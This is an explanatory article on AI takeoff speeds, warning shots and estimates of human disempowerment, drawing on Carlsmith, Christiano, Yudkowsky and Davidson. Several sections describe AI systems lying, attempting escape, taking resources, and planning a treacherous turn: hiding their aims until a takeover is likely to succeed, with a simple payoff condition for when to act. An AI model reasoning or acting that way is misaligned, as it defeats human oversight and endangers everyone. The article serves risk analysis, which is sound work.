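# Probability of human disempowerment under different AI takeoff speeds and warning-shot scenarios

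## What disempowerment, takeoff speed and warning shots mean

In debates about artificial intelligence, human disempowerment means humanity's permanent loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people die. Researchers worry most about misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend and might gain power that nobody can take back. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, and much of the disagreement is about timing. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from important but below human level to far above it. Some expect it to last months, others years or decades. They also disagree about whether a smaller failure, called a "warning shot", will alarm people early enough for them to act.

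All of these terms have rival definitions, and the differences are large enough to change a probability.

### Disempowerment

A very bad AI accident can fall well short of disempowerment. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) treats the two as separate premises in a longer argument. In the first, some AI systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, with a suggested threshold of $1 trillion in damage. In the next, this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. People can prevent this escalation through "correction", which means noticing the behaviour and stopping the system from getting or keeping the power it seeks. Correction is easy when a laboratory sees that its system tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. But if people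 eventually clear those computers, they have suffered a temporary loss of control, perhaps a ghastly one, rather than disempowerment.

Humans could be disempowered even if no single AI system ruled the world. Many AI systems could compete and bargain with one another while humans had no say in the outcome. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human or institution runs it.

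Extinction caused by AI is the extreme case of disempowerment, but people could also be disempowered and live on, even comfortably, in a world whose direction they could no longer change.

"Existential catastrophe" is a further category, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies, and so does a permanent dystopia, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out. If a small group of people used obedient AI to run a dystopia forever, that would be an existential catastrophe even though some humans were still in control. Disempowerment without existential catastrophe is at least conceivable, if the AI systems in charge created a good future. Carlsmith does not assume that humans should always keep power; he worries about AI systems outside human control imposing disempowerment on people.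 He treats "this disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe" as a separate premise with its own probability.

This matters when comparing published estimates. Carlsmith's headline estimate of existential catastrophe by 2070, which requires all his premises to be true, was about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% in his May 2022 update. His implied probability of disempowerment by the same route must be at least as high, because it requires one premise fewer. An estimate of extinction alone would normally be lower than either.

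### Takeoff

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the classic definition of takeoff speed, which is how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Today "fast" tends to mean months or less and "slow" means years, so many takeoffs that people now call slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

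Measuring takeoff in clock time also requires a recognisable start and finish, but "human level" and "superintelligence" are both hard to define. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) avoids these terms by using economic output instead. Under its definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval, because output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy in recent times. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, cites Christiano's comparison to an Industrial Revolution happening 10 to 100 times faster.

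Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines takeoff by what AI could do, even if firms are slow to adopt it. Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the switch and could manage it within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He reasons that a few one-off successes such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and that by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. The starting point corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. By the end point, he thinks, AI very likely could permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to.

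The same future can count as slow under one of these definitions and fast under another. Davidson's best guess is a median of three years from 20% to 100% of tasks, then less than a year to superintelligence. By his measure, that takeoff lasts years, which is slow in the current sense. Bostrom measured from human level, which would make the same takeoff last months. Most people would now call that fast, though Bostrom's own categories would make it moderate unless it took only days.

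The economic yardstick can also give a different result from the others. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to move total output, then moves it abruptly. One reply to the post objects with a calculation. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1% of human output to 100%, which raised the total from about 1 unit to 2. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins, so this takeoff still counts as slow.

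That result depends on AI output tripling each year, though. If it grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Over the preceding four years, total output has risen by about 12% plus any growth in human output, which is far short of doubling. The takeoff is therefore "fast" by Christiano's test, even though AI output took four years to grow from a ten-thousandth of human output to parity.

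Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, proposes another measure of takeoff speed. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that physical technology makes in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists. In the fast view she describes, a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips, produces vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, then rapidly makes centuries of progress. In the slow view, AI must also automate the physical side of its own production, so the change is visible earlier and takes years. She suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. She also notes that people with the shortest forecasts for human-level AI often define it less strictly, so they date the start of takeoff earlier and their takeoff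 looks longer than it would under a stricter definition.

Carlsmith distinguishes a fast takeoff from a discontinuous one, in which progress outruns what past trends would have predicted, and from a concentrated one, in which a single actor ends up far ahead of everyone else. Progress could be very fast and still follow a trend that forecasters had drawn years before. This matters for warning because people can prepare for a fast change that they see coming.

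### Warning shots

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that gives people evidence of a coming catastrophic risk from AI while they can still act. An event can meet this definition even if people ignore the evidence.

Some writers define a warning shot by whether it changes minds. The forum post *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, counts only events that change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. One commenter replied that this is a high bar, which COVID-19 would probably not meet as a warning about existential risk from pandemics. Another pointed out that a very well-written book could meet it. The bigger problem is that people want to find out whether warning shots change minds, and defining them this way assumes the answer.

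Some warning shots do actual harm. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post that grades possible warnings on several criteria, considers AI-assisted pandemics and attacks on critical infrastructure. It mentions a July 2026 cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, though nobody had yet confirmed that AI was involved. Such harm gets attention, but the public may blame something other than AI. Investigators still cannot agree where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to show that an AI model helped someone design a pathogen.

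In a near miss, an AI system attempts something dangerous and people stop it before it does serious damage. Carlsmith's warning shots are mostly near misses in which fairly weak systems lie, try to break out of a contained environment or take resources without permission, and get caught. He includes behaviour that researchers provoke deliberately in a controlled setting. A near miss is more direct evidence about misalignment than a cyberattack by human criminals, but it will affect far fewer people. Developers may also be tempted to make only a superficial fix. Carlsmith warns that a system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid the lies that get detected.

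A demonstration of capability involves no failure. The 2026 post gives the hypothetical example of new software that lets one drone defeat ten drones running the previous best software. Officials who watched this might grasp how powerful AI had become, but they would learn nothing about whether its aims matched anyone's intentions. They might respond by ordering more of the software.

People disagree about whether near misses will happen at all. According to the 2020-era forum post, there is only a very narrow range of ability between an AI too stupid to scare people and one too smart to fail at a takeover, and the chance that an AI within that range gambles on an attempt and fails is about 5%. The person who replied found this plausible only if the failed attempt had to be as grand as seizing a country, since systems that embezzle or threaten their users would frighten people much sooner.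 Carlsmith also expects early warnings, but he expects them to become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will catch. The extreme case is a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it expects to succeed. The lack of warnings beforehand would look exactly like success at fixing the earlier problems.

### Putting the pieces together

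A forecaster can combine speed and warning in one formula. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given that B is true. Then

P(disempowerment) = Σ P(speed) × P(warning | speed) × P(disempowerment | speed, warning)

where the sum runs over each takeoff speed and, within each speed, over "warning" and "no warning". A warning here is an event that actually occurs, and occurs in time. How people respond belongs in the last factor.

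Take fast to mean months or less and slow to mean years or more. The numbers below are invented purely to show the arithmetic.

| Takeoff | Warning? | P(speed) | P(warning or none, given speed) | P(disempowerment, given both) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.018 |
| Fast | No | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.096 |
| Slow | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| Slow | No | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.028 |

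The products add up to 0.198, or 19.8%. Because the probabilities of the two speeds add up to 1, this is the risk of disempowerment given that some takeoff happens. Anyone who thinks there may be no takeoff would need to add a row for that case.

In this invented example, a warning lowers the risk by 10 percentage points at either takeoff speed. But the risk is about 12% across all the futures with a warning (0.074 divided by 0.62) and about 33% across those without one (0.124 divided by 0.38), a difference of 21 points. The difference is larger than 10 points because 90% of the futures with a warning are slow ones, and slow futures are safer in this example with or without a warning. A forecaster who reports only the risk with a warning and the risk without one has mixed the effect of the warning with the effect of takeoff speed.

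Changing a definition can cause a similar error. Suppose someone adopts a broader meaning of "fast", which raises P(fast) from 0.3 to 0.5, but changes nothing else. The total rises to 25%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The risk figures have to change along with the definition.

The formula allows warnings to either raise or lower the risk. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models rival developers, a warning shot can speed up the race between them under some conditions. If a warning in a slow takeoff raised the risk to 0.25, instead of the 0.1 in the table, the total would be 28.2%. The formula also allows a slow takeoff to be more dangerous than a fast one. One passage in *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that researchers may halt a project with one obvious danger threshold, but may reach a gradual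 danger through small steps that nobody evaluates carefully.

Published estimates seldom supply all of these inputs. Davidson gives a full distribution for P(speed), conditional in his simulations on full automation by 2100, but says that his framework cannot predict whether unaligned AI would kill everyone. Carlsmith gives a total risk and discusses takeoff and warnings, but neither is among his six premises, so a reader cannot tell how much his number would change if takeoff were fast or a warning came. The 2026 post on warning shots grades its scenarios pass, uncertain or fail, but gives no probabilities for them. Forecasters thus most often leave out P(warning | speed) and the risk for each pairing of speed with warning or no warning. In a study for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend conditional forecasts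 because a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can infer very little about whether a given action would change that chance.

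## Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether slower progress is safer

Much of the argument about takeoff speed and warning goes back to a long dispute between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both think AI systems might take control of the world from people. Christiano expects years of visible upheaval first, while Yudkowsky expects little or none and doubts that people would use the time well if they had it.

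### The case for a slow takeoff

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, so someone will probably build it first. He also argues that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would have nearly as large an effect on the world. If both claims are true, AI will transform the economy before anyone can build a system able to seize control of it. He adds that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that would only transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits.

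*MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* dates the main debate over this essay, between Yudkowsky and Christiano, to 14 September 2021 on Discord. The main counterexample in their exchange is the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery that humans have, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful, so the intermediate versions should be worth a lot. Yudkowsky thinks humans still show that a small change in design can unlock ability in many fields at once, and that developers might find such a change before cruder AI has had four years to spread through the economy. He also expects regulation to hold the cruder AI back, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if permission to sell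 it takes years.

Yudkowsky also denies that gradual improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself would produce gradual results. He compares it to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If that average is 0.999, about one neutron in 22,000 remains after 10,000 rounds. If it is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start.

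Christiano accepts the feedback but disputes the timing. He expects that at some point AI will make people and AI together twice as productive at AI research, and that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If one system could race to superintelligence in a day, he argues, then a system built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. This kind of gradual progress can still be quick. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings never total more than 24 months, and the first takes up half of that time.

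Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly failed to find something to bet on. Christiano was willing to predict that income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would grow smoothly. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano later proposed treating AI revenue as evidence anyway. If, on the fast view, takeoff is equally likely to begin at any point on a logarithmic scale between annual AI revenues of $10 million and $10 trillion, then reaching $100 billion without a fast takeoff rules out two-thirds of that range. That should shift the odds by a factor of three towards a slow takeoff, so someone who began at 30% for a fast one would drop to 12.5%.

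One critic replied that believing in a sudden takeoff doesn't imply any particular revenue forecast for lesser AI, just as the conservation of energy doesn't imply any particular half-life for tritium. This defence is fair while the revenue stays modest, but it fails if lesser AI transforms the economy, because that would be a slow takeoff.

*Takeoff speeds* is mostly a forecast, but the argument that slower progress is safer follows fairly directly from it. Weaker systems would fail first, at a scale people survive, and researchers could study those failures before facing the same problems in stronger systems. Governments, which usually regulate after something goes wrong, would also have these early failures to respond to. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, think the extra time for safety work is important enough that people should generally push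 for a slow takeoff when they can. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This depends more on small capability gaps between generations than on having many years.

### Christiano's probabilities

Christiano has put about 30% on a fast takeoff, which he defines as a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it, and 10–20% on the wilder kind that Yudkowsky imagines. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the first figure as about a third. Christiano chose this threshold believing that nothing in the historical record met it. A commenter then pointed out that AI Impacts had found two equally sharp accelerations, roughly around the agricultural revolution. Christiano conceded the mistake, though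 he distrusts the data.

In 2023 he published estimates for several bad outcomes. "Powerful AI" here means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build; 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of AI takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war |
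| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% AI takeover; 9% other mass death; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

By takeover he means that AI systems govern the world after people failed to build ones that share their values or care a lot about helping them. His numbers imply that most people survive in about half of these cases. The 22% is therefore his closest figure to disempowerment, while the 46% is closer to existential catastrophe and includes futures that humans ruin without losing control to AI. The time limits are slightly inconsistent, because the 7% covers a takeover "some day" but the total that includes it covers only ten years. He asked readers to treat all of these numbers as having half a significant figure.

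The same distinctions help interpret his spoken estimates. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* quotes him from a podcast as giving a 10–20% chance of AI takeover and a chance closer to 50/50 of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. The headline used the second number, which is much closer to his 46% than to his 22%.

None of these estimates is conditional on takeoff speed, but together they limit how risky each kind of takeoff can be. If 30% of takeoffs are fast and the overall risk of takeover is 22%, the risk in a fast takeoff cannot exceed about 73%, even if slow ones are perfectly safe. If fast takeoffs are twice as dangerous as slow ones, the risks are about 34% and 17%, and slow takeoffs account for more than half of the total risk because they are more likely. Christiano gave the 30% and 22% figures at different times, so this is only a check on how they fit together.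 Still, someone who holds both numbers thinks that people might survive a fast takeoff and that a slow one could easily go wrong.

### Whether anyone would react

Extra time helps only if people use it. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, about AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Yudkowsky argues that fire alarms make it socially acceptable to leave the building. He cites a psychology experiment in which smoke fills a room. Students who are alone respond 75% of the time, but students in a group are much more likely to sit still because they fear looking foolish. Yudkowsky expects no event to serve as a fire alarm for AI. He thinks people who wait for one will act too late to help much in the best case, and in the average case will not act until it is essentially over.

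This argument works at any takeoff speed, and Christiano accepts a good deal of it. In 2022 he wrote that a strong consensus would probably not form until AI systems already posed a meaningful existential risk each year, and that even then people might respond in a totally unproductive way. But a response may not require consensus. A few developers and governments could agree in advance to stop if a system showed dangerous abilities on a particular test. The test result would then serve as an alarm even if the public disagreed about what it meant. A slow takeoff would not ensure that developers honoured the agreement.

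In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, returned to the subject in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that people used to predict the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". They say each incident happened in the least worrying way possible, usually in a contrived laboratory setting, and by the time a slightly more competent attempt happens, people treat it as old news. The incidents are no longer confined to laboratories, since OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, but people could come to treat real break-ins as old news too.

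Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. A disaster that leaves survivors will almost necessarily come from a fairly weak AI. If a terrorist used one to make a pathogen, AI companies could reply that the world quickly needs better AI to defend against pandemics. But Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an overreaction could help. American officials who already wanted to topple the government of Iraq used the September 11 attacks as an opportunity to do so, and officials who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a small AI disaster in the same way. That is a reason to prepare, and a slow takeoff would leave more time to do it.

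### Whether weak systems teach anything about strong ones

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compares AI developers unfavourably with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable causes to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line. They understood the spacecraft well enough to learn from the fire what to change. AI developers cannot yet do this when a model misbehaves. They retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

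If that remains true, more years of failures would lead to more retraining but not much more understanding. However, the tools for studying models could improve during those years. Early failures could also still teach developers something even if they must get the final, dangerous system right on the first attempt, just as rocket engineers learn from engines that explode on a test stand. The disagreement is about how closely a weak misaligned system resembles a strong one.

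Yudkowsky doesn't expect slower progress to give reliable warning, because an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its ability to hide its intentions improves smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators will not act against them, because it would get caught, but a later system that is certain it can hide everything will. This is called the treacherous turn, and it is the main objection to relying on warning shots during a slow takeoff, since there may be many weaker systems without any of them revealing that a stronger one would turn on its operators.

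The objection assumes that a misaligned AI is patient and has something worth waiting for. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt 0, and continued obedience some value b in between, the AI attempts a takeover only when its chance of success is greater than b. If b is 0.9, the first attempt has at least a 90% chance of success, so people will probably get no warning. If b is 0.2, the AI tries as soon as its chances pass 20%, and most such attempts fail. A system that expects its developers to replace it within months has much less reason to wait, though it could wait for its successors if it cares what they do.

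Yudkowsky grants that some earlier system will be too naive to hide well. It will half-understand its situation and avoid a few things its operators would dislike, and he expects the operators to be pleased that it has learned what they consider bad. In his more hopeful version, they recognise the danger, stop, and try to fix it, but fail because alignment is too hard. Either they go ahead anyway or somebody else does, so the warning doesn't change the outcome even though they heeded it.

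### How a slow takeoff could add risk

Each year that AI improves without a disaster makes the next warning sound more alarmist. But familiarity could also make precautions seem normal. Nuclear power became familiar, and people now take it for granted that reactors need extensive safety measures. Which of these happens probably depends on whether people blame AI for accidents in the meantime.

Dependence is a harder objection to answer. Past societies have mostly given up dangerous technologies when they had little to lose. Airships were already losing out to aeroplanes before the *Hindenburg* burned, and chemical weapons do little against a prepared army. By the end of a slow takeoff, companies and governments might rely on AI for most of their work, and switching it off would be ruinous. People also stop checking tools that are usually right, as they have with calculators. Businesses would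 still have commercial reasons to demand reliable AI, but a system planning a treacherous turn would be very reliable until it acted.

A slow takeoff also gives more developers time to build dangerous systems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord see an advantage in having many developers, because it makes the world less vulnerable to a treacherous turn or any other single failure. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI. If one loss of control is enough to doom everyone, the risk is 40%. If the other systems can contain the damage from up to five failures, the risk is about three in a million. The second estimate is far too low, because developers who use similar methods would tend to fail together. Still, the risk depends heavily on whether well-behaved AI systems can restrain a bad one.

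Small steps can also add up to a large risk. Twenty upgrades that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe carry a combined risk of about 18%, and a review board that would refuse a single 18% gamble might approve every one of them. This calculation assumes that nobody learns anything along the way. If engineers made each upgrade half as risky as the one before, the total would be only about 2%. Small steps are safer when each one reveals something about the next, but a system that hides its aims would prevent engineers from learning this way.

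A slow takeoff also does not guarantee a balance of power. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* page lists a 2019 post by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo titled *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. "Soft" means slow here, and a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. The argument is that if AI makes progress ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at today's pace, perhaps enough to win a war. In 2021 Christiano argued that heavy investment by rivals makes it hard, though not impossible, to pull ahead. Both can be right, since competition shortens the lead while faster progress makes each month of it a larger advantage. The outcome depends on whether rivals can copy or steal advances as fast as the leader makes them.

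A takeoff may end badly for people even if no AI sets out to harm them. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a scenario in which AI is more or less aligned at first, property rights exist and Earth is protected, but it still expects ordinary humans and most of their interests to die out within decades. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* includes a gradual loss of control, so he does not treat a slow takeoff as safe in itself.

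### Hurrying now to go slower later

If time during takeoff is so valuable, it might be worth reaching takeoff sooner to get more of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many people at the company considered the safest combination to be a slow takeoff and short timelines, meaning little time until human-level AI arrives. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument from outside the company, though its two authors do not fully accept it. They agree that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be better still, but the argument for hurrying is that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely.

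They give two main reasons. The first is that only a few companies now lead the field, all of them Western when the post appeared, and they might coordinate more easily than a larger, more varied group would later. The second is "overhang", a stock of unused computing power. If developers pause while chips keep improving, whoever starts again can jump ahead abruptly. Using the chips as they arrive would avoid the jump.

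The overhang argument is weaker than it looks. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that when takeoff begins before investment has peaked, as it would on short timelines, investing more makes takeoff significantly faster. The biggest overhang in that model is in software efficiency, and reaching it sooner does not remove it. This is only one model, but it contradicts the argument for hurrying in the very case that argument relies on.

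One commenter on the post guessed that a pause gains six months at today's level of AI but loses three months at a more advanced level. Hurrying does the reverse, so it is better only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand. Another commenter estimated that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff is worth ten earlier months, which would clearly favor hurrying. But the ratio would be far lower if the systems that people study during takeoff are hiding what they would do later.

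A third commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, and compared policies across two possible worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and the chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. This result comes entirely from the 5% and the 50%, which the commenter made up, and anyone who thinks that acceleration makes takeoff faster would swap them.

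The combination is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. If the first one-year doubling of world output starts in 2030, a complete four-year doubling must begin by 2026 for the takeoff to count as slow. Very short timelines therefore leave little room for a slow takeoff in his sense, though the takeoff could still be continuous.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a different case for moving reasonably soon. People alive today will die without better medicine, so superintelligence might raise their life expectancy even if it carried a considerable risk of disaster. Someone could accept this and still think a later date would be safer.

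### Which disagreements are about speed

On speed, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether cruder AI will transform the economy before more advanced AI arrives, whether one change in design can unlock many abilities, and whether self-improvement will take months or hours. Evidence such as world output, AI revenue and measurements of how much AI already accelerates AI research can bear on these questions before anything terrible happens.

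Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about alignment when they argue over whether failures in weak systems resemble failures in strong ones, whether developers can find and fix the causes, and whether AI trusted to help align its successor would deserve that trust. The treacherous turn is also an alignment question, because a misaligned system that waits to act against its developers can appear after ten years of gradual progress as easily as after ten days. Whether governments would respond to a warning is a question about institutions, and the two men agree on it more than their reputations suggest.

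Yudkowsky imagined the world economy doubling over four years before dangerous AI arrived, and concluded that everyone would still die. This shows that the disagreement over how hard alignment is matters more to him than the one over takeoff speed. A slow takeoff can reduce the risk only if alignment is solvable with several extra years but not in a fast takeoff. Suppose someone gives that case a 30% chance, with a 40% chance that alignment is solvable even in a fast takeoff and a 30% chance that it is too hard either way. They should expect a slow takeoff to cut the risk from 60% to 30%. Someone who is 95% sure that alignment is too hard either way should expect a cut of at most five percentage points, however slow the takeoff is.

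## Davidson's model and later estimates of how long takeoff would last

Forecasters have tried to calculate how many extra years a slow takeoff would provide. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy models the time it would take AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Later work covers in more detail what happens once AI can do AI research by itself. None of these forecasts estimates how likely people are to lose control at a given takeoff speed.

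### How much harder the last tasks are

Davidson estimates how long takeoff would last by dividing how much AI has to improve by how fast it improves. He measures improvement in "effective compute", which is the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of the training algorithms. Researchers count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. If new algorithms get the same result with a tenth of the FLOP, each FLOP counts as ten.

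Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them (10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, compared with 10^32). But he thinks the ratio could plausibly be as low as 10 or as high as 100 million, and there is little evidence for any particular value.

OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as to train GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two improvements as big as that one might cross the gap, which would mean a gap of about 90,000 times in training computation.

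Comparing human brain sizes gives a much smaller gap. People with 10% bigger brains score about 5 points higher on IQ tests, so a brain ten times bigger would score about 120 points higher if the trend held that far, which it may well not. Davidson thinks 120 points would be enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times bigger takes about 100 times as much computation to train, because it also needs more data, so the gap would be only about 100-fold.

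The brain comparison puts intelligence on a single scale, but AI can be far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others. Davidson points out that we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most of them farmed, without coming close to machines that can do everything. If AI gets to 20% in a similar way, automating the remaining 80% could take a very long time.

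On the other hand, automating a fifth of somebody's job is hard, because the tasks depend on one another and businesses usually take decades to reorganise around a new technology. AI that could take over a fifth of the work after only a year of adjustment might already be nearly good enough to take over the rest.

### How automation shortens takeoff

Better algorithms, chips that do more FLOP per dollar, and more spending all increase the effective compute in the largest training run. Davidson expects investment to grow faster once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth, which he guesses will happen when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks.

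Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, while a company can keep increasing the share of the world's chips it devotes to one training run. Once that share stops rising, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year. The average is roughly threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years.

That calculation leaves out help from AI. If AI takes over a fraction x of the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x). It can rise further if companies run enough copies of the AI to do far more of those tasks than people did. But the tasks that only people can do still limit output, and under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the total gain is at most a factor of 1/(1−x)³.

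| Share of tasks automated | Minimum increase in output | Maximum increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Davidson's own guesses for AI research are near the bottom of these ranges, at about 1.3 times with 20% of tasks automated and 1.8 times with 40%. He expects AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it might be doing 40% of those in AI research.

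His full model simulates all of this year by year. With more realistic limits on investment and no help from AI, takeoff lasts about 12 years. When AI speeds up research, it lasts about five. Davidson then runs the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considers plausible, and the median drops to about three years. Part of that drop comes from the possibility that AI research is especially easy to automate. The rest comes from the fact that takeoff must be short if AI is easy to build. For example, if fully capable AI needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, the gap cannot be 10,000-fold.

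### Davidson's distribution

Davidson gives his personal probabilities in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 post about the report. The probabilities are conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by 2100, where AGI means AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The first column of figures is his main forecast.

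| Length of takeoff | 20% to 100% of tasks in the economy | 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research | Tasks in the economy, if AGI is much easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Davidson warned that these probabilities were "still very much in flux" and not robust, and that the 10% for under three months was especially unreliable. That figure, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about having no warning, comes mostly from his judgement. Only about 1% of takeoffs in his simulation lasted less than 0.3 years, but he adjusted the results by eye because the simulation leaves out some kinds of sudden progress, as well as various delays in training and using new systems.

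Takeoff looks slower in the second column because it is measured from an earlier point, when AI can automate 20% of AI research but is not yet speeding up that research very much. By the time AI can automate 20% of the whole economy, it is probably speeding up AI research substantially.

The last column assumes that AGI would take about 10^31 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, instead of Davidson's median of 10^36, and gives a 40% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. In 2023 Davidson thought AGI was unlikely by 2030. Readers who now expect it sooner than he did should probably use the last column if their reason is that AGI looks easier to build than he assumed. They have less reason to use it if they expect AGI sooner only because companies are spending more.

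Davidson found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10^38 FLOP. AI progress was already fast and he expected it to get faster, so takeoff would last more than ten years only if the last tasks were extremely difficult.

### When AI improves its own software

Chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can install new software in an afternoon. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson examine what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who would then improve the software further.

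A feedback loop like this doesn't have to accelerate. Money in a savings account with a fixed interest rate compounds, but it never doubles any faster. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* treats AI research as one case of the more general question of whether a feedback loop accelerates. For AI research, that depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

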